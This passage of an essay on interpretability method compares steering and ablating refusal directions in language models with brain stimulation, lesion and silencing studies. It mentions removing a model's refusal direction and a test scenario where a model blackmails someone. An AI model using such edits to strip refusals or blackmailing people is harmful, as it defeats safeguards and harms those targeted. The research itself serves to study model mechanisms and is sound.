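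Philosophers call a causal claim proportional when it describes the cause at the right level of detail for the effect. The standard example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. If she pecks at a scarlet target, "it was scarlet" is a true but too narrow explanation, because crimson would also have worked, and "it was coloured" is too broad, because green would not. In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward says that proportionality concerns how fully a causal claim represents the dependencies relevant to the effect. A direction computed only from requests about weapons might likewise be too narrow a description of what causes refusal. Ablating it and then testing requests about fraud would show whether it is.

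### From a cause to a part of a mechanism

Even when a cause is stable and specific, identifying it may not explain how it produces its effect. A randomised trial can show that a drug cures a disease without showing how. Similarly, most steering results establish that an edit at one point changes the output, but do not show what happens before and after that point.

Researchers who call their work "mechanistic interpretability" disagree about how much of a causal mechanism a study must describe. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of "mechanistic", ranging from a claim about causal mechanisms inside the network to anything that the interpretability field produces. Some researchers set a stricter standard than any of these and require a complete causal path from input to output, which few early studies would meet. For example, the work on "induction heads",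 which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence such as ABABA, describes only one part of the path.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, for whether something is part of a mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises its two requirements. First, the component must be a part of the whole. Second, intervening on the component must change what the whole does, and engaging the whole's behaviour must change the component. The evidence comes from three kinds of experiment.

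| Experiment | Spatial memory in a rat | Refusal in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Inhibit the hippocampus and test the rat in a familiar maze | Ablate the direction and count refusals |
| Stimulation | Excite the hippocampus and look for a change in navigation | Add the direction and count refusals |
| Observation | Let the rat navigate and record from the hippocampus | Give the unedited model new prompts and record the component |

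Strictly, either interference or stimulation could meet the first half of Craver's test, but running both is safer because their results can differ when there is a backup. Neither tests the second half, which requires observing the model working normally. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse when added might never be active when the model refuses without steering.

Observing a language model's activations is easy, but the result can be meaningless. If a researcher finds r by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, the component along r will necessarily differ on average between those two sets. Finding that difference again on the same prompts adds no evidence, so the test needs new prompts, preferably ones that resemble each other. Neuroscientists who study conscious vision keep the stimulus constant by using binocular rivalry, in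 which each eye sees a different picture and the person's experience alternates between them. Jalal-Kamali's prompts partly achieve this control, because they were all of one kind and the model derailed on only some of them. Comparing derails and direct answers to the same prompt would not help, because the activation at the end of the prompt is the same whatever the model goes on to write, and any difference would have to appear in later activations.

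Mckilliam treats mutual manipulability as a fallible guide, partly because some real parts of a mechanism fail the test. The myelin sheath insulates a nerve fibre and speeds up its signals, but firing the nerve has no detectable effect on the sheath's ability to insulate. A constant component that the model needs on every prompt would fail in the same way. The test can also pass things that aren't parts of the mechanism. A rat running a maze uses its motor cortex, and damage to the motor cortex spoils its navigation, but the motor cortex may have nothing to do with spatial memory and may only carry out the movements that the researcher uses to measure memory.

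The motor cortex problem seems to me the more worrying one for steering.

A direction late in the model might only raise the probability of phrases such as "I'm sorry". It would be active whenever the model refuses, adding it would produce apologies, and ablating it would remove them. It would therefore pass all three experiments without having any role in the decision to refuse. Scoring whether the model withholds the information, whatever words it uses, would help to distinguish such a direction from one that affects the decision.

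A network may also have more than one correct list of parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, find more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings, and what looks like one feature at one setting divides into several at another. Williams and colleagues suggest that different divisions may suit different purposes, as a biologist may study cells or whole organs, although researchers often treat the variation as a fault in the tool. If Williams and colleagues are right, a refusal direction that passes Craver's test is a part under one division, but a finer division might split it into several.

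### The objection that interventions on a whole are fat-handed

Critics have argued that Craver's test is incoherent as stated. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, pointed to a conflict with Woodward's conditions, which the test relies on. Suppose activity in the hippocampus is part of what it is for a rat to navigate. Anything that starts the rat navigating also starts that activity. But a whole does not cause its parts, so the navigation can't have caused the change in the hippocampus. The intervention must have reached the hippocampus by a separate route, which Woodward's second condition forbids.

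Every intervention on a whole is fat-handed in this sense, and more careful experiments would not change that. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that Craver faces a dilemma. If Woodward's conditions apply in full, nothing passes the test, so mechanisms have no parts. If the whole may count as a cause of its part, being a part becomes a kind of causation, which Craver denies.

A causal claim can be justified even when the available interventions are fat-handed. The moon's gravity causes the tides, yet any process that moved the moon might involve another massive body whose gravity also pulled on the sea. The claim is still justified because Newton's theory predicts what would happen if only the moon moved. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model would do if only its judgement of harm changed.

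Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) that the critics confuse different questions, including what makes something a part of a mechanism and how scientists find out. On their revised account, something is a part because it lies causally between the start of the mechanism and its end. Experiments in both directions are evidence that it is a part, but they don't define parthood. Harinen had already developed a similar idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014).

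The reply works well for language models. A researcher who wants a model to refuse changes the prompt, which comes before both the activation and the refusal, so there is no need to intervene on refusing as a whole. Observation tests whether the prompt affects the component, while addition and ablation test whether the component affects the output. Both are ordinary causal experiments. Together they still do not show that the prompt affects the output through the component, because a changed prompt could raise the component and cause the refusal by separate routes.

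### Parts that are not necessary

Consciousness researchers have a related dispute about sufficiency. For more than 20 years, they have described their aim as finding the smallest set of brain processes sufficient for a conscious experience. Mckilliam argues that this is a poor description of their research. One area of the brain is closely tied to the experience of seeing faces, but nobody thinks it would produce that experience if kept alive in a dish. The definition also excludes anything that isn't necessary for consciousness, so researchers argue over whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary when they want to know whether it is part of the mechanism.

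Mckilliam instead proposes looking for things that make a difference and using mutual manipulability to distinguish a mechanism's parts from outside causes and effects. His example is a turbocharger, which uses a car's exhaust to force more air into the engine. Many cars run without one, and a car that has one uses it mainly at high revs. But pressing the accelerator changes what the turbocharger does, and disabling the turbocharger changes how the car runs. A model of that car would make worse predictions if it omitted the turbocharger. Mckilliam concludes that the turbocharger is part of the mechanism but not a necessary part, and that the same may be true of the prefrontal cortex.

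The argument about the turbocharger is convincing. Applying it to the prefrontal cortex is less secure, because the argument works best there for overall states of consciousness, which Mckilliam defines partly by abilities such as planning and directing attention. Damage to the prefrontal cortex clearly impairs those abilities. Someone who asks only whether a patient still has experiences can accept this and still deny that the prefrontal cortex is part of the mechanism for having them. Whether it is part of the mechanism depends on what the mechanism is supposed to explain. The same problem arises for a model's "refusal", which could mean an apology or a failure to provide the information.

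For steering, the main benefit of Mckilliam's approach is that it helps interpret partial results. Jalal-Kamali's direction was not strictly necessary, since some derails still occurred after it was ablated. Under this approach, the direction could still be a part of the mechanism that other parts can partly replace, provided that it is also active when the unedited model derails. But the approach admits many more parts, so researchers need to use stability and specificity to identify the important ones.

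### Swapping in values from real inputs

Craver's test can show that a component belongs to a mechanism without showing what the component does there. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop in *Causal Abstraction*, addresses the component's role. The researcher writes a simple causal model of how the network might solve a task and specifies which activations correspond to each of the model's variables. The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the causal model predicts exactly what the network should output after the swap.

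Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. In a run on 6 + 1 + 5, S is 7. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold S from this run into a run on 2 + 3 + 4, where the correct answer is 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 7 + 4 = 11. If those activations held only the first number, the answer would be 6 + 3 + 4 = 13, and if they had no effect on the answer, it would stay at 9. Repeating this over many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the answer expected under the hypothesis.

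The method extends to directions, which are spread over many neurons. The researcher replaces only the component along r and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

h' = h − (h·r)r + (h_source·r)r

In the two-number example, swapping the component of (7, 1) into (2, 1) raises the component from 2 to 5 and gives (3.8, 3.4). For refusal, the simple model might be that the network classifies a request as harmful or harmless and refuses if it is harmful. Swapping in the component from a harmful request should then make the network refuse a harmless one, and the reverse swap should make it answer a harmful one. Swapping between two harmful requests, one about weapons and one about fraud, should change nothing. If the network starts discussing weapons in its reply about fraud, the direction carries the topic as well as the classification. Ordinary steering has no equivalent of this last test,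 because it pushes every prompt the same way.

Swapping also keeps the component at a value that some real input produced, while addition can push it beyond any such value. Adding v to (7, 1) raises the component to 10, but the highest value among the three original activations was 7. If no prompt ever takes the component to 10, the model's response may be weak evidence of how it reaches its usual answers. As with any patching, a swapped-in value may still combine unusually with the rest of the activation. Researchers can keep the steered component within its normal range by recording it on a large set of ordinary prompts and choosing a steering strength that stays inside that range.

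## What stimulating brains did and did not show

A strong electric current in the brain can make an animal move, eat or see flashes of light, whether or not the stimulated cells normally help to produce those effects. Neuroscientists therefore had to worry about signal strength long before anyone steered a language model. The most convincing stimulation experiment used a weak current in monkeys that were already judging a real image, and measured how much the current changed their judgements.

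### Motion judgements in monkeys

In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neurons that respond most strongly to the same direction are grouped in columns, so a fine electrode can activate mostly cells tuned to one direction, such as upward. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiment alongside the team's recordings from MT.

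Each monkey watched a patch of moving dots for a second or two. Some of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest moved at random, so the task was harder when fewer dots moved together. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and received a drink for a correct answer.

Before each experiment, the researchers recorded from the cells near the electrode tip to find their preferred direction and the part of the visual field they responded to. They showed the dots in that part of the visual field, moving either in the preferred direction or in the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they also applied a current of 10 microamps while the dots were on the screen. If the monkey's brain uses these cells to judge motion, the current should make the monkey report the preferred direction more often.

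The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of them, and at 29 of those 30 the monkey chose the cells' preferred direction more often. If the effect at each site had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the other sites, the chance of at least 29 out of 30 going the predicted way would be about 3 in 100 million. The other 32 sites showed no clear effect, even though the cells there also had a clear preference.

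The researchers could also express the effect as a change in the image. Let c be the percentage of dots moving together, positive for the preferred direction and negative for the opposite one, and let f(c) be the share of trials on which the monkey reports the preferred direction without any current. With the current, that share was roughly

f(c + s)

where s is a fixed amount. In one experiment s was 7.7, so the current changed the monkey's choices about as much as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction. In another experiment s was 20.1. For comparison, a monkey in one of the recording sessions needed 6.1% of the dots to move together to get 82% of its answers right. The smaller effect was therefore about as strong as a motion signal that a monkey could only just use.

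### What made the result convincing

The researchers used recordings to predict the effect of stimulating each site before they stimulated it. In one case, cells at two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating the sites biased the monkey in opposite directions. A general disturbance or a loss of attention can't explain these opposite biases. The comparison is also stricter than the usual control with a random steering vector, because both sites were in the same area of the same animal and each had its own predicted effect.

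Other details count against a motor explanation, in which the current moves the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights. The position of the lights varied from site to site and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The effect also shrank or disappeared when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells didn't respond to. The monkey earned its drink by judging the dots correctly, so it gained nothing by following the current.

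The effect also depended on the strength of the current. When the researchers raised it to 80 microamps, the bias towards the preferred direction disappeared and the monkeys did worse overall, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation in the visual cortex. Using only the stronger current would have shown that disturbing MT impairs performance on the task, but not that the cells signal direction.

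Newsome and colleagues did not conclude that most motion perception depends on MT, because they had chosen a display that suited MT neurons and gave other visual mechanisms little information. Uka and DeAngelis later found that stimulating MT cells, many of which also respond to depth, biased judgements about large differences in depth but not about small ones, although some of the cells were sensitive enough to support both. The same stimulation can be sufficient to shift one judgement and insufficient to shift a closely related one, and recording from the cells would not have revealed the difference. Cicmil and Krug add that such failures are rarely published, partly because they are hard to interpret.

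### Faces

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, used a similar design for a more complicated judgement. Monkeys decided whether noisy images showed a face while the researchers stimulated small clusters of cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area. Stimulating face-selective cells made the monkeys answer "face" more often, and the effect was larger at more selective sites. As in MT, the recordings predicted which way the answers would shift.

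The best-known human case is less specific. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, studied one patient with electrodes on the right temporal lobe. Stimulating two sites half an inch apart distorted how faces looked to the patient. The news site Medical Xpress, in *Precisely targeted electrical brain stimulation alters perception of faces, study finds* (2012), wrote that the doctors had found two clusters of nerve cells that are "critical for face perception". "Critical" suggests that the patient could not perceive faces properly without them, which is a necessity claim. The distortion is compatible with that claim, but a current might also distort perception by sending abnormal signals out of a region that is not necessary for perceiving faces.

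Results in other patients vary. Cicmil and Krug describe one study in which stimulating face-selective sites usually made patients hallucinate faces or briefly stopped them from naming familiar ones. In another study, stimulating a known face area produced either no sensation or a plain spot of light. The studies differed in both their patients and the pattern of the current, so it is difficult to say what activity in the area contributes to seeing a face.

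Even in monkeys, "face area" may be too narrow a name. In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, stimulation strongly distorted the monkeys' perception of faces and didn't affect their perception of many other objects, but it did change how they perceived apples and cartoon houses. The cells might detect faces and respond weakly to anything similar, or they might detect a shape that faces and apples share. Stimulation would affect face judgements in either case. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use face areas to make this point to people who study neural networks. Stimulation and lesions showed that the areas are causally involved in perceiving faces, but didn't show what the areas compute or how later regions use the result.

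Researchers had a similar difficulty when they stimulated a body-selective area in monkeys. They expected to affect how the monkeys distinguished bodies from objects, without affecting other categories. Their paper, *It is not just the category*, instead attributes the effects to "a complex interplay of factors".

### The same current, a different behaviour

The hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain, helps regulate hunger and thirst. Stimulating it can make a rat eat, drink or gnaw, even if the rat has no obvious need to. Early researchers concluded that each behaviour had its own circuit and that the stimulated rat was in a state much like natural hunger or thirst.

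Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski challenged this conclusion in *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968). They began with animals that reliably did one thing when stimulated, such as eating. Then they removed the food, left other objects in the cage and continued the stimulation. An animal could come to do something else, such as drinking, just as reliably as it had eaten. The electrode had not moved, so they inferred that the link between the current and a particular behaviour was partly learned.

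If the experimenters had offered only food, the site would have looked like a feeding centre. In Mackie's terms, the food was one of the other conditions needed for the current to produce eating. With different objects in the cage, the same current was sufficient for a different behaviour. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970), in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation*, argued that the hypothalamus is much less anatomically specific than most researchers assumed. They also described significant differences between natural hunger or thirst and the state of an animal that eats or drinks because of a current.

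An earlier experiment had found that the current did more than one thing. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate when it could, a sign that the current was rewarding. The researchers could not produce eating without this effect. That leaves open whether the current made the rats hungry or made whatever they were doing more attractive. Hunger was probably involved somehow, since depriving the rats of food often made them stimulate themselves much more.

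The same mistake is easy to make with steering vectors. Suppose the only way a model can misbehave in a test scenario is to blackmail someone. A vector that makes the model more reckless in general will then look like a blackmail vector. Testing the vector in a scenario where the model could also lie, steal a file or do nothing would help distinguish the two.

### Which cells the current reaches

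Researchers know where they put an electrode but are less sure which cells it activates. The MT experiment relied on an earlier estimate that a current of 10 microamps directly activates cells within about 85 micrometres of the tip, which is roughly the size of a column. Newsome and colleagues chose sites where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres along the electrode's path, but they could not check the preferred directions of cells to either side.

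In 2009, Histed, Bonin and Reid looked at the activated cells directly, using a microscope and a dye-like signal that brightens when a cell is active. Even low currents activated a sparse, scattered set of neurons, some of them millimetres from the electrode's tip. This is probably because the current excites axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to another, and an axon passing the electrode may belong to a cell some distance away.

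Activity could spread a long way through MT and still favour one direction of motion if columns with the same preference are connected to each other, as Newsome and colleagues had already noted in another visual area. This could explain why stimulating sites a quarter of a millimetre apart produced opposite biases despite the spread. The experiment would then support a claim about cells that prefer upward motion, wherever they are, rather than about one compact cluster.

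### Evoked and natural activity

It is also unclear whether the stimulated cells behave as they would during normal perception. The 7.7% figure describes the monkey's choices. Different patterns of activity could lead to the same choice, so the figure doesn't show that the current and the extra dots produced the same pattern.

Training experiments suggest that electrical stimulation and real images can produce quite different patterns of brain activity. Ni and Maunsell taught monkeys to detect a weak current in a small patch of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Cicmil and Krug describe how the monkeys then became worse at detecting real images in the matching part of the visual field. Retraining them on images restored this ability but made the current harder to detect. If the current and the images had produced the same activity, learning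 to detect one should have helped the monkeys detect the other.

Training also shows that little can be concluded from the mere fact that stimulating a site influences behaviour. After thousands of trials, monkeys learned to report weak stimulation in every visual area tested, from the primary visual cortex to the inferotemporal cortex. Apparently, almost any site can come to guide behaviour if the animal has a reason to use it. This objection applies less to the MT result, because the reward depended on the dots, so the monkeys had no reason to learn about the current.

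Newer methods give researchers more control over the activity they evoke. *Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation* (2026) introduces a system that sends random pulses through several electrodes, records the responses and learns which patterns of activity the electrodes can produce. Researchers could use it to check whether the electrodes can produce a pattern recorded during natural behaviour before trying to reproduce it.

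### The dispute over motor cortex

Researchers who mapped the motor cortex usually stimulated it for less than 50 milliseconds, which makes muscles twitch. In *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002) stimulated it for 500 milliseconds, about as long as a monkey takes to reach for something, and saw whole actions. At one site, the monkey's hand closed into a grip and moved to its mouth from wherever the hand had started, and the mouth opened. At 279 of 324 sites, stimulation brought some part of the body to a repeatable final posture.

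Which muscles the current activated depended on the arm's starting position. At one site, it activated the biceps and bent the elbow if the arm was straight, but activated the triceps and straightened the elbow if the arm was bent. Graziano and colleagues suggested that the motor cortex contains a map of postures, arranged by where the hand ends up around the body. The disagreement over whether stimulation evokes twitches or actions goes back to the 1870s, when Fritsch and Hitzig evoked twitches with brief pulses and Ferrier evoked apparently purposeful movements with longer stimulation.

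Strick (2002), in *Stimulating research on motor cortex*, questioned whether stimulation can reveal what the cortex does, and critics have argued that a long train of pulses spreads to other regions. Others suspect that the current "hijacks" the cortex by blocking the cells' natural activity and replacing it. Some of Graziano and colleagues' own observations fit this suspicion. A monkey reaching for fruit broke off, held the evoked posture until the current stopped and then reached again. If an obstacle was in the way, the hand pressed against it instead of going around. The movements also occurred under anaesthesia, though less strongly and consistently. The currents, usually between 25 and 150 microamps, were also stronger than those used in MT.

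If hijacking is the right description, long stimulation of the motor cortex resembles setting a component to a fixed value. In MT, the monkeys still responded to the dots while the current was on, so the signal from the current combined with the visual signal, as happens in activation addition. Fixing a value can show what later stages do with a signal, but not how it interacts with the brain's existing signals.

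The defence rests partly on how natural the movements looked, with the hand speeding up and slowing down smoothly as in a normal reach. Better evidence comes from 50 sites where the researchers had also recorded cells that responded both to touch on part of the body and to objects near it. At all 50, stimulation produced a movement that could protect that part. For example, where cells responded to objects near the left temple, stimulation closed the eye, turned the head away and raised the left hand.

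These recordings gave the researchers some reason to expect a particular result, as in the MT experiment. But many movements could count as protective, while the monkeys in that experiment had to choose between only two lights. Graziano and colleagues call cortical stimulation "nonphysiological" and advise caution. They accept that a site might contribute to many movements and that the current might evoke only the most strongly represented one.

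### What a predicted, graded effect adds

Despite these problems, stimulation can still provide evidence about function. Graziano and colleagues point out that in several areas that control eye movements, stimulation produces movements similar or identical to voluntary ones. The MT result supports a stronger argument. If the brain never used these cells to judge motion, there would be no reason to expect extra activity in cells that prefer upward motion to produce reports of upward motion. The effect was also limited to dots in the part of the visual field those cells respond to, and its size was comparable to that of a weak real signal. All of this is much easier to explain if later stages already use activity in those cells as evidence of upward motion. The link between selectivity and effect size in the face experiment supports the same kind of reasoning.

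The early hypothalamus experiments lacked this support, because nothing recorded at a site predicted whether the rat would eat, drink or gnaw. The argument also has a gap, because the current might work by activating connected cells elsewhere, and the brain might normally use those cells instead of the ones at the electrode. Stimulation alone can't rule this out, and Newsome and colleagues also relied on lesions of MT.

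Stimulation can also help show what cells signal if competing accounts predict different behaviour. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* describes an experiment in which monkeys judged the rotation of a cylinder made of two transparent sheets of dots moving in opposite directions. The cylinder appears to turn one way if the sheet moving right is in front and the other way if it is behind. Some MT cells prefer a combination, such as rightward motion in the near sheet. If stimulating them added only a signal for "right" or only a signal for "near", it would favour neither rotation, because both include rightward motion and a near sheet. Only a signal for the combination should change the monkey's answer, and Cicmil and Krug report that stimulation shifted answers towards the combination the cells preferred.

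## What lesions and silencing in brains showed

Before Newsome and colleagues stimulated MT, they damaged it to find out whether monkeys need the area to judge motion. As in other lesion studies, they looked for the loss of one ability while others remained intact.

Lesions are permanent, but researchers can also silence an area temporarily. They can cool it, inject a drug such as muscimol that stops cells from firing for hours, or use optogenetics, in which light switches genetically modified cells on or off within milliseconds. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes a trade-off that affects all these methods. If researchers silence too little of an area, the rest may be enough for the task and the area will seem unimportant. If they silence too much, they may attribute to the area a deficit caused by silencing its neighbours.

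### Damage to MT

In a study published in 1988, Newsome and Paré lesioned MT on one side of the brain by injecting a toxin that kills cells. A single injection destroyed 2 or 3 square millimetres of cortex. They aimed it at the cells that respond to the part of the visual field where the moving dots would appear. Each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, so the half handled by the intact side served as a control.

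They measured the monkey's threshold, the percentage of dots that had to move together for the monkey to judge the direction correctly on 82% of trials. The day after the injection, thresholds in the affected half of the visual field were 3 to 8 times as high as before. Thresholds in the other half hadn't changed, so the monkey was not simply tired or less interested in its reward. It could still judge the orientation of faint stripes in the affected half as well as before. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

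With daily practice, the first monkey's thresholds returned to normal within a week. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed all of MT on one side. This monkey's thresholds never fully recovered, but the lasting deficit was smaller than in the first week, which suggests that pathways outside MT partly compensated for the loss. If the researchers had waited a week before testing the monkey with the small lesion, they would have found no deficit.

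Newsome and colleagues also pointed out that the lesions didn't show what MT contributes. MT might only keep active another area that carries the direction signals. The stimulation results make this unlikely, because general activity would not bias a monkey towards "up" when one site is stimulated and "down" when another is.

### Double dissociation

The lesioned monkeys lost sensitivity to motion but kept their sensitivity to stripes. The two tasks may use different parts of the brain, or they may share a resource that the motion task needs more of. If judging motion takes 80% of the resource and judging stripes takes 40%, damage that leaves 60% will impair only the motion task, even though both depend on the same tissue.

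A second case with the opposite pattern rules out this explanation, because no amount of damage to the shared resource could impair the stripes task but spare the motion task. In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber called such a pair a double dissociation.

Two patients with damage on one side of the brain each had impaired perception of a different kind of motion. First-order motion consists of moving differences in brightness. In second-order motion, the average brightness stays the same and something else moves, such as a patch of higher contrast. *Impairment of the perception of second order motion* (Vaina and Cowey, 1996) described one patient, and *The selective impairment of the perception of first-order motion* described the other.

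| Site of damage | First-order motion | Second-order motion |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the human equivalent of MT | Normal | Impaired |
| Around the probable location of visual areas V2 and V3 | Impaired | Normal |

The second of these papers concludes that the brain computes the two kinds of motion at least partly separately. The qualification is needed because the two patients do not show where the pathways separate or how much they share. Vaina and Cowey thought the pathways might separate in MT or at an earlier stage.

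A double dissociation can also occur in a system that has no separate part for either task. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut described a neural network that had learned to turn written words into meanings. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired abstract words, and severe damage to another set mostly impaired concrete words. No part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word, but concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the second set, which refined the network's rough initial output. A researcher who saw only the errors might have concluded that the network stored the two kinds of word in different places.

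Opposite patterns can also arise by chance if researchers test many patients and report the most striking pair. This objection applies less to the two motion patients, because each showed the same selective loss on several tasks.

### Stimulating and silencing LIP

MT sends signals about motion to other areas, including the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). When a monkey reports its decision by looking at one of two lights, many LIP cells fire more and more as evidence builds up for the light they represent. These cells might help make the decision or only reflect one that the brain makes elsewhere.

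Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, tested this by stimulating 24 sites in two monkeys. On a random half of the trials, they applied a current of 10 to 20 microamps from when the dots appeared until the monkey moved its eyes. Stimulation made the monkeys slightly more likely to choose the light that the stimulated cells represented. The effect was equivalent to making another 2.1% of the dots move in the matching direction for one monkey and 1.0% for the other.

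The current also made the monkeys quicker to choose that light and slower to choose the other. It never triggered an eye movement, so it didn't just push their eyes towards the light. When the monkeys only had to look at a single light, the current changed their reaction times by about a millisecond.

Hanks and colleagues used a model to explain why LIP and MT stimulation had different effects. In the model, the brain keeps a running total of the evidence. Evidence for one direction raises the total, evidence for the other lowers it, and the monkey decides when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. A current could add to every new piece of evidence, or it could start the total closer to one limit.

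In the monkey with model fits for both areas, MT stimulation acted like extra evidence, and LIP stimulation acted like a head start of 16.9% of the distance to the decision limit. With no overall motion in the dots and no other bias, this head start would raise the share of choices for the light it favored from 50% to (1 + 0.169)/2, or about 58%.

Ten years later, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) found in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* that monkeys seemed able to do without these cells. They first recorded from both areas. Given a neuron's activity on two trials with the same motion but different choices, an observer could tell which trial led to which choice 70% of the time with an average LIP neuron and 54% of the time with an average MT neuron, where guessing would give 50%. Judging by these recordings, LIP looks much more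 closely involved in the decision than MT.

The silencing results suggested the opposite. Katz and colleagues injected muscimol into one area at a time and used electrodes to check that the cells had stopped firing. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5%. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The LIP results are compatible with a range from roughly a 9% loss to a 2% gain, so LIP could still make a small contribution, but not one as large as MT's.

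The LIP injections did affect another task, in which the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered locations. They chose the location on the side opposite the injection less often. So the drug had changed brain function, even though it had no clear effect on the motion task. Katz and colleagues suggested that the current in the earlier experiment might have worked by activating areas connected to LIP. They also considered whether other areas had compensated for the loss of LIP, but saw no sign of this within or across sessions.

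Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find compensation for the silenced cortex. They silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as the earlier studies and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two lights had come on first. In the first session, all four became biased against the light on the side opposite the silenced area. In the sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on about 60% of trials when that light was the correct choice and on 80 to 100% when the other light was correct.

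The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. The cells stayed silent throughout, so other cells must have taken over. The change was specific to the task, since two of the monkeys still tended to ignore a treat on the affected side at the end of the experiment.

Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced only some of the relevant cells, which would have made the effect smaller and compensation faster. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different tasks, so the amount of silenced tissue may not fully explain the different results. The later study also found no consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. It mainly found a bias, which Hanks and colleagues' model would predict if LIP activity affects the starting point of the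 running total. Stimulation biased the monkeys towards a light and silencing biased them against it, so LIP probably contributes to these decisions. The evidence that monkeys need LIP to weigh the motion is much weaker.

All three studies tested LIP cells that represented one of the lights, and Katz and colleagues suggested putting the moving dots in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells represented instead. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* describes a later study in which silencing LIP did impair decisions about visual patterns. By contrast, the article says, the 2016 study examined only LIP's role in planning eye movements. LIP may therefore be more important for interpreting an image than for choosing where to look.

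### Cells that can bring back a memory

Stimulation and silencing also gave different results for the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. In 2012, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues, in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, tagged cells there that were active during a chosen period, making them sensitive to light. A drug in the mice's food blocked the tagging, so the researchers withdrew it when they wanted tagging to begin.

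The mice first spent five days getting used to one box, where the light had little effect. The researchers then withdrew the drug and gave the mice electric shocks in a different box, which tagged the cells active there. Back in the first box, where they had never been shocked, the mice froze about 15% of the time when the light was on. Freezing is a typical sign of fear in mice.

The light did not cause freezing in mice that had gone through the same procedure without shocks, although it activated a similar number of cells. It also had no significant effect in mice whose cells had been tagged in a third, harmless box, even though these mice had received shocks elsewhere. These are strong matched controls because the groups received the same light in the same region but differed in what happened while their cells were being tagged.

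Freezing rose to about 25% when the researchers shortened the tagging period, which left fewer unrelated cells tagged, and to about 35% when they stimulated both sides of the brain. Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time when returned to a box where they received shocks, so the light was a weaker trigger than the box.

Liu and colleagues warned that the cells might not be necessary for recall, because signals can reach CA1, a later region of the hippocampus, without passing through the dentate gyrus. The same laboratory had already bred mice without working connections from the dentate gyrus to the next region, CA3, and these mice could still learn to fear a place and remember it.

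The review *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reports that silencing the whole dentate gyrus often impairs the formation of new memories but spares recall. Silencing only the 6 to 9% of its cells that were active during learning does impair recall, while silencing a similar number of randomly chosen cells does not. Puzzlingly, then, silencing a small part of the region can impair recall more than silencing all of it.

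One possible explanation is that the brain relies on another route when the whole region is silent, but keeps using the region's signals when only the important cells are missing. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in their methods. Similarly, ablating one direction in a language model might change a behaviour that survives the removal of a whole layer.

The review compares stimulation experiments to hot-wiring a car. The car starts, but this doesn't show how the ignition normally works.

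### Sudden and permanent loss

A silenced area may appear necessary because the rest of the brain has not yet adjusted to losing it. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) tested this with skills that animals were known to perform after permanent lesions. Rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat had its own precise way of moving. Rats that lost their motor cortex could still do this 5 to 10 days later. But silencing a much smaller part of motor cortex with muscimol sharply reduced performance in five trained rats.

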